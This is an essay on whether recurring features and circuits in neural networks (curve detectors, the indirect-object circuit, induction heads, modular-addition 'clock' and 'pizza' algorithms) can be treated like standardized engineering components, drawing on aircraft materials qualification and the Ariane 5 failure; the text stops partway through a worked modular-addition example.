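# Whether recurring features and circuits in neural networks can serve as standardized components

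## Features, circuits and the claim that they recur

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs, universality is the claim that networks trained separately end up with similar internal parts. The research is slow and usually covers one network at a time, so how widely its findings apply depends on whether similar parts recur in other networks.

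### Networks and how they come about

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. The multipliers are called weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths and how they connect. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations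 to the program's memory.

Developers choose a neural network's architecture, its training data and a score for its outputs. The training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

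A training run starts from random weights. A number called the seed determines these weights and the run's other random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds will end with different weights, but they may still have the same mechanisms, because different weights can carry out the same computation. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Comparing two networks weight by weight therefore won't show whether they share mechanisms, so researchers need a larger unit to compare.

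### Features

The usual example of such a unit is the curve detector. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron in this family responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated an image that strongly activated one neuron, that neuron's activation gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

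The researchers also generated images from scratch to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, and they got curves. Artificial drawings of curves activated the neurons, but straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. The researchers could also work out a procedure for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that procedure, the result behaved much like the original. They conceded that the neurons might still respond to something else in rare cases. Even so, this is about the best evidence anyone has for what a neuron detects.

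A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations at any moment are a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a combination of the neurons in fixed proportions. A curve detector is the simplest case, where the direction involves only one neuron.

Researchers have never quite agreed on what counts as a feature. Olah observes that a definition requiring a property people can put into words excludes any feature people do not understand. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, since an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" would then qualify. Olah leans towards calling features the independent units into which a network's activations can be broken down, but admits that this is fuzzy. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack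 of a satisfying definition among the field's open problems. This matters for universality because it is hard to say that the same feature has formed twice without a rule for what counts as a feature.

### Circuits

Explaining how a network computes something requires both its features and the connections between them. A circuit is a set of features or components, together with their connections, that carries out a particular computation. For example, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are part of a small circuit. They receive input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights where the orientations match and negative weights where they are opposed.

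The best-known circuit in a language model identifies indirect objects. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, puts John before Mary in the opening clause, with "Mary" still the answer.

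GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of activations at each token's position. Its attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and each earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of what is there. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the indirect-object task to 26 of those 144 heads.

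The main path through the circuit has three steps. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) use this signal to turn the attention of the "name mover heads" away from both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately and found that, for each of the three name movers, the name at the position it attended to was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

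To show that a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing it and seeing how the output changes. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but later parts of the network may rely on its usual output, so zeroing it can cause additional disruption. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps grammatical information but discards information about which name occurs twice. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that an average may be a value the component never produces. For example, if a component's activations lie around a circle, their average is the centre. Researchers can avoid this problem by substituting the component's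 activation from another real input.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads that do not normally move the name to the output started doing so, which they called "backup name mover heads". The list of parts in a circuit can thus depend on which parts the experimenter has already removed. The circuit also failed the hardest test its discoverers set, so even this much-studied example is an incomplete account of how GPT-2 small does the task.

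### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

Curve detectors are convenient because each neuron corresponds to one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

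The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 500 neurons can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along those directions interfere a little, which does little harm if each feature is rarely present.

In the smallest case, two features share one number. Positive values stand for the first feature and negative values for the second, so a ReLU applied to the number recovers the first, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present at once and partly cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the features become rarer, the ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least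 half of each feature's variance unexplained.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training produces arrangements of this kind on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuild the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W holds the weights and b is an adjustable offset. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when features were common, but more than two, in overlapping directions, when they were rare.

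These experiments show that superposition can happen, but not how much of the mess in a real network comes from it. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured this. Features could instead be at right angles to one another but out of line with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues add a third possibility, that a neuron may respond to several features because this lowers the prediction error, even without superposition. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron, and its inputs fall into four equally common types, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one type only, the average prediction error (in the logarithmic measure that language models train on) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two types, the error is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

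All of these accounts require a way to find directions that are not neurons, and since 2023 the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, small network that approximates each activation vector x as a sum, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where the dᵢ are the entries in a large dictionary of directions and fᵢ(x) is the strength of entry i on this input. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the strengths themselves, which pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few entries. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. They looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 entries and argued that its typical entry was interpretable in a way that the layer's neurons were not.

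There are good reasons not to treat dictionary entries as the network's true features. An autoencoder may split one concept across several entries or merge several concepts into one, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns. It also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Shi and colleagues review a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that used a common test of how well a language model can predict when an entry will be active from a description of it in words. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 0.90, and autoencoders whose directions stayed frozen at random values scored 0.87. Being easy to describe is therefore weak evidence that an entry corresponds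 to a real part of the network. This also weakens counts of the features that two networks share when those counts rely on such entries.

### The claim of 2020

Olah and colleagues made three claims in *Zoom In* and labelled all of them speculative. The first two were that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

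Olah and colleagues started from the accepted finding that the first layer of an image network trained on natural images reliably learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that pick out edges at a particular angle. They asked why recurrence should stop at the first layer if later layers also hold meaningful features. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would be active on many of the same images and still be different features. A proper test would characterize several features in detail, show that the same features form in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them each time.

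They had not run that test, and they called their own evidence "anecdotal". It consisted mainly of two families of early-vision features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. They showed both families in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image networks with different architectures. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, rather than the more usual ImageNet. On this evidence they suspected that universality was likely true. They left open whether low-level vision was typical or an exception, which seems right given how little of a network those two families make up.

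They recognized that the answer would affect how researchers study neural networks. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Universality might also hold only in part, so that some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others afresh for each model. The question matters for language models too. Rai and colleagues point out that many of the detailed studies used toy or small models, and that their findings help with large models only to the extent that features and circuits recur. The question was still open six years later, when *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) called universality a "foundational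 conjecture".

### Strong and weak universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles govern what networks learn, but the features and circuits that implement them are somewhat arbitrary in any given network. Bereska and Gavves (2024) use the same distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* and list the seed and the architecture among the factors that could affect which features and circuits a network learns.

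Taken literally, the weak version is very weak, because two networks could follow a common principle without sharing any parts. The experiment by Chughtai and colleagues gives it more substance. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task that includes clock arithmetic as a special case. For any such group, there is a mathematically derived, fixed list of circuits that solve the task, and a network can use several of them at once. The networks consistently used circuits from the list, but the choice of circuits, their number and the order in which they formed during training varied between random seeds.

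In its useful sense, weak universality therefore means that networks use mechanisms from a limited family, but which ones they use varies from network to network. This is a specific version of one of the intermediate possibilities described in 2020. Even with a complete and correct periodic table of these mechanisms, a researcher would still have to examine each new network to learn which ones it contained.

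Engineers can predict much of what a new machine will do because they build it from standardized parts whose behaviour someone has already measured. Nobody builds neural networks this way, but if similar mechanisms keep forming in different networks anyway, measurements of one might hold for the others and help predict what a new network will do.

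## What a standardized component lets an engineer infer

A standardized component is a part made to a written specification, so buyers can identify it by type and look up how it behaves. Engineers use tests of some copies to infer how other copies will behave, and use the behavior of the parts to infer how the whole machine will behave. These inferences rest on five premises, and a recurring mechanism in a neural network could satisfy only some of them.

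### The five premises

Let K be a kind of part and B the way it behaves. The inference needs all of the following:

1. Identity: a cheap check shows that the new system contains a part of kind K.
2. Characterization: parts of kind K behave in way B, with known variation from one to the next.
3. Range: the conditions in the new system lie within those for which someone has measured B.
4. Independence: the part's surroundings do not change B, or they change it in a known way.
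5. Combination: a rule leads from the behaviour of the parts to the behaviour of the whole.

Carbon-fibre composites, which aircraft builders buy as resin-soaked sheets and harden with heat, are a good example of what a specification adds. Tomblin, Ng and Raju (2001) set out a test plan for such materials in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

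Part of their identity check compares the infrared spectrum of a new batch with the original. The new spectrum must contain every peak in the original, and an unexplained extra peak is grounds for rejecting the material. A few readings are enough because the specification fixes the fibre, the resin and the critical production steps, so the check only has to confirm that the supplier followed it.

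Characterizing a part means measuring what it does, under which conditions, and how much copies vary. In a worked example by Tomblin and colleagues, 18 specimens from three batches broke at between 91,500 and 104,500 pounds per square inch at room temperature, with an average of 98,200. They combined these results with tests at other temperatures to get a design value of 87,000, which at least 90% of the material should exceed. The specification keeps later batches similar to the tested ones, and without it the test results would be a poor guide to the strength of later batches.

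The same material averaged only 61,100 pounds per square inch when damp and at 180°F (82°C), so a strength figure is of little use without its operating range, the conditions under which it is known to hold. Tomblin and colleagues let designers interpolate between tested temperatures but advise against going above the highest one without new tests, because strength can drop unexpectedly.

A part's range covers the conditions that somebody has listed and measured, such as temperature or load. Independence is the further assumption that nothing else about the surroundings matters, so the part behaves the same way in any machine with the same listed conditions. The two are easy to confuse because a part's surroundings affect it partly by setting those conditions. Standard interfaces make independence plausible by limiting how neighbouring parts can interfere. In *Reusable Software Components*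 (FAA, 2004), guidance on aircraft software meant for several different systems, the FAA asks developers to analyse every interface and adjustable setting, as well as any behaviour of the component that could harm the system around it.

A specification helps least in predicting how components will behave in combination, because the rule for that usually comes from physics. The resistances of resistors in series add up, whoever made them. Composites are harder to predict. Tomblin and colleagues warn that a new material that matches the old one in single layers may not match it in stacked layers or finished components, so builders have to test those as well.

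Small doubts about the premises add up too. If each of the five premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 25%.

### The guidance unit of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 lost its guidance about 30 seconds into its first flight, swerved and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry's report, traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. This component had a good record and was practically the same as the one in Ariane 5's predecessor, Ariane 4, particularly in its software.

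Part of that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it this way for earlier Arianes so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

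While it ran, the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number went over the limit and the unit shut itself down. The rocket's main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

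The identity premise held because the unit was of the known type, and the characterization premise held because the unit did work on Ariane 4. The range premise failed. The failure is better classed under range than independence, even though the new rocket changed how the unit behaved, because velocity is a condition that a specification can list and a test can vary.

The developers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The unit's specification did not mention the resulting limit, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it, so no document allowed an engineer to compare the two.

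Testing did not catch the problem either. Engineers had tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. Simulations of complete flights could have exposed the fault if they had included the real unit, but the engineers used a software stand-in, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified.

A back-up unit with the same hardware and software was on the same trajectory, and it had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds before the main unit. If two units each fail on one flight in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on about one flight in a million. That calculation does not hold for a design fault, because identical copies share it. Mechanisms that recur in many networks could share weaknesses in the same way.

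Lions and the board concluded that a declaration of operating limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. In later guidance on reusable software, the FAA asks for a similar document, a data sheet that lists a component's functions, limitations, assumptions and known problems. Builders may reuse an accepted component without another FAA review of its data only if it is unchanged, stays within its stated limits and raises no new concerns. Nobody writes such a sheet for a mechanism produced by training, so researchers have to find its limits by experiment. People can miss a limit even in software they wrote themselves, as happened with Ariane 5.

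### How many networks a researcher must examine

US aircraft rules quantify the characterization premise. The section *Material strength properties and material design values* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires designers to use a strength that 99% of the material meets, with 95% confidence, when the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity. In redundant structures, where other members can take over the load, 90% is enough. The 95% confidence requirement accounts for the chance that the tested specimens are unusually strong. A method that meets it sets the value too high at most one time in twenty.

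The same reasoning works for a mechanism. Suppose it forms in a fraction p of all training runs of a certain kind. The chance that n randomly drawn runs all contain it is pⁿ. If a researcher finds it in all n, the 95% lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/n), because any smaller p would give that result a probability below 0.05. If one run lacks the mechanism, the bound is the p for which pⁿ + npⁿ⁻¹(1 − p) = 0.05.

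| Runs examined | Lower bound if all have the mechanism | Lower bound if one lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 9 | 72% | 57% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

A mechanism found in five out of five runs could still be missing from 45% of all runs. Matching the aircraft standard for redundant structure takes 29 runs without an exception, and the stricter standard takes 299. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott studied Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using nine training runs with different seeds for each of four model sizes. Nine is a lot by the field's standards, but a mechanism that appeared in all nine runs of one size would have a lower bound of only 72% on how often it appears at that size.

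Characterizing a mechanism requires at least establishing that it is present, but researchers also want to know how well it works. The same sample sizes apply when they measure a score. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a statistical reference, gives the size of random sample needed to be confident that a certain share of a population lies above the lowest value in the sample. If researchers score a mechanism in 29 runs and the lowest score is 93%, they can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such runs would score above 93%.

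Materials engineers manage with fewer tests. Tomblin and colleagues recommend 55 specimens at room temperature, in five batches of 11, to establish a 99% value for compressive strength. This number is enough because they assume that strengths follow a bell curve and pool results from several temperatures. Researchers can't assume a bell curve when they record only whether a mechanism is present, because the result is yes or no. If they scored the mechanism instead, they would have to justify any curve they assumed for the scores.

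The bounds in the table hold only for random draws from a defined population. Training runs that differ only in their seeds nearly meet this condition. The population is every run with the same architecture, data and training procedure, and a random number generator draws the sample. However, a developer who discards failed runs would bias the sample.

Runs of different architectures don't support the same inference, because nobody has defined the population of possible architectures or drawn from it at random. Trott points out that developers mostly build models for particular research or commercial purposes, not to cover the space of possible models. Designers also borrow from one another, so five recent transformers may be closer to one independent observation than to five. Even if the four image networks in which Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors had been random draws, the lower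 bound would have been only 47%.

Pooling the runs does not solve this. If a mechanism appeared in all 36 of Trott's Pythia models, the lower bound on its average frequency across the four sizes would be 92%. The bound for any one size would still be 72%, and there would be no bound for a fifth size. The network people most want to predict is usually like that fifth size, because it is newer or larger than those already studied.

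The aircraft rule avoids this problem by requiring tests on "material meeting approved specifications", so the specification defines the population. Tomblin and colleagues treat a new fibre, resin or weave as a major change that earlier test results do not cover. By analogy, a new architecture or a new kind of training data would call for new measurements.

### The extrapolator's circle

A researcher might still argue that a mechanism in the new network is the same as one in a network already studied, so the old measurements apply. This argument faces what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, extrapolation is worthwhile only when people cannot fully study the target itself. But to rely on the studied case, they have to know that the target resembles it in the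 relevant respects. If finding this out requires a full study of the target, the extrapolation is pointless.

Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins have a higher risk of cancer, but it would be unethical to test by experiment whether the exposure causes it. To find out whether humans are more like rats or mice in this respect, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all of them. In the second, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Evidence on DNA damage also favoured the rat, so the rat was the better model.

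The researchers only needed to compare the stages at which a difference was likely and would have changed the answer, rather than trace the whole path from poison to tumour in humans. Steel calls this comparative process tracing. It works only if researchers already know which stages those are. After reading the book, Trott thinks many extrapolations in biology and the social sciences are premature.

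Engineers often extrapolate without comparative process tracing. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) suggests that some extrapolations may not require it, and standardized parts look like such a case. Tomblin and colleagues ask for 55 specimens to characterize a composite's compressive strength in one condition, but only eight to show that material from another factory is equivalent. The National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP), which maintains a shared database of composites, presents this saving as its main benefit to aircraft manufacturers. A composite's properties depend heavily on how the manufacturer processes it, so the FAA does not let newcomers simply copy values from the database. It does accept them after a limited set of equivalence tests, according to Hempe (2010), in *Acceptance of Composite Specifications and Design Values Developed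 using the NCAMP Process*.

This suggests a reply to the circularity objection. An engineer must study the target to know that it contains a part of kind K, but identifying a part can take much less work than characterizing it. The circularity is a problem only when the two take about the same amount of work.

Some mechanisms in neural networks are easy to check for. In his Pythia study, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token. He ran ten short stories through each model and averaged each head's attention to that token. A laptop was enough to do this for all 36 models at 16 stages of training. By contrast, Wang and colleagues needed a long series of ablations and other tests to work out what the heads in a single circuit of GPT-2 small did.

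However, Trott notes that the right attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient for showing what a head does, because the pattern shows where the head gets its information and not what the rest of the network does with it. Testing eight specimens can be enough to judge a composite because its supplier has held everything important constant, which nobody has done for an attention head.

Researchers could measure how often a quick check is wrong by fully characterizing the mechanism in a random sample of networks that pass it. If the check were right for all 29 networks in a sample, they could be 95% confident that it is right for at least 90% of the population they sampled. Only the sample would need full characterization, and researchers could use the quick check alone for every later network from that population. They would also need a rule for when two mechanisms count as the same,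 and Trott proposes several axes of comparison for this.

### Would automated analysis make shared parts unnecessary?

Trott argues that a theory of which networks share which mechanisms would be useful even if software could take any new network apart quickly and reliably, leaving perhaps no reason to infer anything about it from other networks. First, the theory would express what makes two networks similar, which would itself be a sign of progress. Second, automated analysis of many networks would produce a huge amount of data, and researchers would need a vocabulary to describe how the networks are similar and different.

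Both replies are fair, but they defend the theory more than its use in prediction. Someone who only wants to know whether one particular network is safe could accept both and still prefer to analyse that network directly, since testing the item itself, when possible, gives better evidence than testing similar items. The aircraft rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let a builder use higher strength values than usual after testing a specimen of each individual item before use, which they call "premium selection".

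Automated analysis would be premium selection for neural networks, and it would replace some of the five premises. Identity and characterization would no longer depend on other networks. Independence would matter less, because the software would study each mechanism in the network where it operates. Range would remain a problem, because the software can test only some of the inputs the network will receive. Combination would also remain a problem, because engineers would still have to predict what the network does from a complete list of its parts. Measurements from other networks could help with range in particular, by showing the conditions under which the same kind of mechanism has failed.

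Engineers also cannot analyze a network directly until it exists. Developers deciding whether to train a larger model, or what to guard against when they do, have only earlier networks as evidence.

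## What it takes for two networks to share a mechanism

Researchers use several rules to decide when two mechanisms count as the same, and two networks can match by one rule but not by another.

### Six standards of sameness

Listed roughly from loose to strict, two networks or parts of networks could share:

1. Input-output behaviour: they give the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. Correlated activations: a neuron in one is active on the same inputs as a neuron in the other.
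3. Directions after a rotation: the activations of one match those of the other once someone has rotated the space they lie in.
4. Causal role: changing the part has the same effect on the output in both.
5. Algorithm: both reach the output through the same intermediate steps.
6. Weights: the numbers themselves are the same, apart from rearrangements such as swapped neurons.

Two networks can meet the first standard without sharing a mechanism. In addition modulo 59, for example, sums that reach 59 start again from 0, as hours do on a clock. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so a network could memorize every answer and behave exactly like one that calculates them. The last standard is too strict to be useful, because networks trained from different seeds practically never meet it. Most comparisons therefore use a standard in between.

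Two networks may store the same feature along different directions, so comparing their activations neuron by neuron can miss it. Researchers often look instead for a rotation, or a more general linear map, that turns one network's activations into the other's. In a related method, model stitching, they join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer and test whether the combined network still works. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that such methods measure the right thing, since networks are highly nonlinear and may learn similar features in different ways. Even a good match shows only that two layers hold similar information, which later layers may use differently.

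To test whether activations play a proposed causal role, researchers swap them between inputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two before the third. A researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6, records the activations that supposedly hold the subtotal 9, and inserts them while the network computes 1 + 2 + 3. If the proposal is right, the output changes from 6 to 12. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Two networks share an algorithm by this test if every intermediate value in the algorithm passes in both networks.

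Mechanisms can also correspond in ways that these standards leave out. Biologists classify nerve cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections, and Trott proposes five similar axes for comparing parts of networks. The minimum is a match on the functional axis, which means the parts do the same job, wherever they are. On the positional axis, they are in the same layer or at the same relative depth, though the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary and need not match. On the developmental axis, they form at the same stage of training, for example after 2 billion tokens. On the relational axis, they interact with other parts in the same way. On the configurational axis, they correspond to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

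Induction heads match on four of these five criteria, by Trott's count. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Induction heads do the same job in models of various sizes, develop in similar ways during training, work with a head that attends to the previous token, and tend to be at similar relative depths. Position and timing mainly help an engineer find a mechanism, since a head in the expected layer could still do something else. Function and relations are better guides to how the mechanism will behave.

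### One network can fit many explanations

Saying that two networks share an algorithm is simplest if each network has only one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is true of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

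They found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were always consistent with the activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and searching the network for neurons that passed every interchange test. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

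When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

XOR is an extreme case because its four distinct inputs offer few chances to rule out an explanation. Even so, the result weakens any claim that two networks share an algorithm if the evidence is only that a researcher proposed one and found it in both. A different algorithm might fit both networks just as well, and two research teams could describe identical networks differently.

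Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This reply suits engineers, who mainly want predictions, but it works only where the rival explanations make the same ones. Two explanations that fit every tested input may still predict different behaviour on an untested one.

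### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing between rival explanations by not naming an algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other, and estimate equivalence by comparing families of networks.

To test whether two models share a mechanism, researchers can make copies of each model and alter components that make no difference to the task. The altered copies should still run the original algorithm. In each round, the researchers draw two copies of each model and give all four the same inputs. They check whether a copy of the first model is closer to the other copy of that model or to a copy of the second model. Two copies are closer the more accurately linear maps can turn each one's activations into the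 other's. The researchers then repeat the check starting from a copy of the second model.

If the two models share an algorithm, the sibling should be closer only about half the time. If they don't, the sibling should almost always be closer. Let s be the number of checks in which the sibling is closer over n rounds. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Each round contains two checks, so s = n gives a congruity of 1 and s = 2n gives 0.

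To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva used a task with known solutions. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six solutions by hand and converted them into transformers. Four solutions sort the list first, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of them replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count appears twice. For each solution, they trained 100 networks of various sizes to reproduce its intermediate steps.

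Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions, which all begin with the same step, and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

The next test used the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten altered copies of each model and compared them on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, for reasons that are unclear.

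Engineers could use a score like this to check quickly whether two networks share a mechanism. Researchers could interpret a small Pythia model, show that a large one is congruent with it, and skip interpreting the large one. But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, which may account for some of the gap between the families. Sun and Toneva also found that congruity can be substantial for quite different tasks. GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 identifying parts of speech had a score of 0.48, slightly above the average among the sorting solutions. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

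The score also depends on how researchers alter the models. Alterations that disturb a model's activations more will move siblings further apart, making it easier for an unrelated model to appear just as close. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations determines how finely they compare algorithms.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Addition modulo n is a good test of these standards because the networks are small and the mathematics is exact. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity that trained networks arrange the numbers from 0 to n − 1 in a circle. The number a becomes the point

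E(a) = (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

where f is a whole number called the frequency. With f = 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock. With f = 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways of adding with these circles. The clock, which earlier researchers had found in a transformer, adds the angles of the two points to get

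(cos(2πf(a + b)/n), sin(2πf(a + b)/n))

To add two angles, the network has to multiply their coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can do this multiplication. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is correct.

The pizza adds the points themselves, as vectors:

E(a) + E(b) = 2cos(πf(a − b)/n) · (cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n))

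The part in the second pair of brackets has length 1, so the length of the whole vector is 2|cos(πf(a − b)/n)|. The vector's direction depends on a + b, but its angle is half what it should be, and the vector may also point the opposite way. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and ReLUs can compute absolute values easily. Up to a constant factor, the score for c is |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n). The name refers to the pair of opposite slices of the circle in which the vectors for each answer lie.

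For example, when n = 59 and f = 1, the sum 20 + 45 = 65 wraps round to 6. The points for 20 and 45 are at angles of 122.0° and 274.6°. The clock adds these angles to get 396.6°, which is a full turn plus 36.6°, the position of 6. The pizza adds the points' coordinates, (−0.53, 0.85) and (0.08, −1.00), to get (−0.45, −0.15). This vector points to 198.3°, and doubling that angle gives 396.6°, so the pizza also gets 6.

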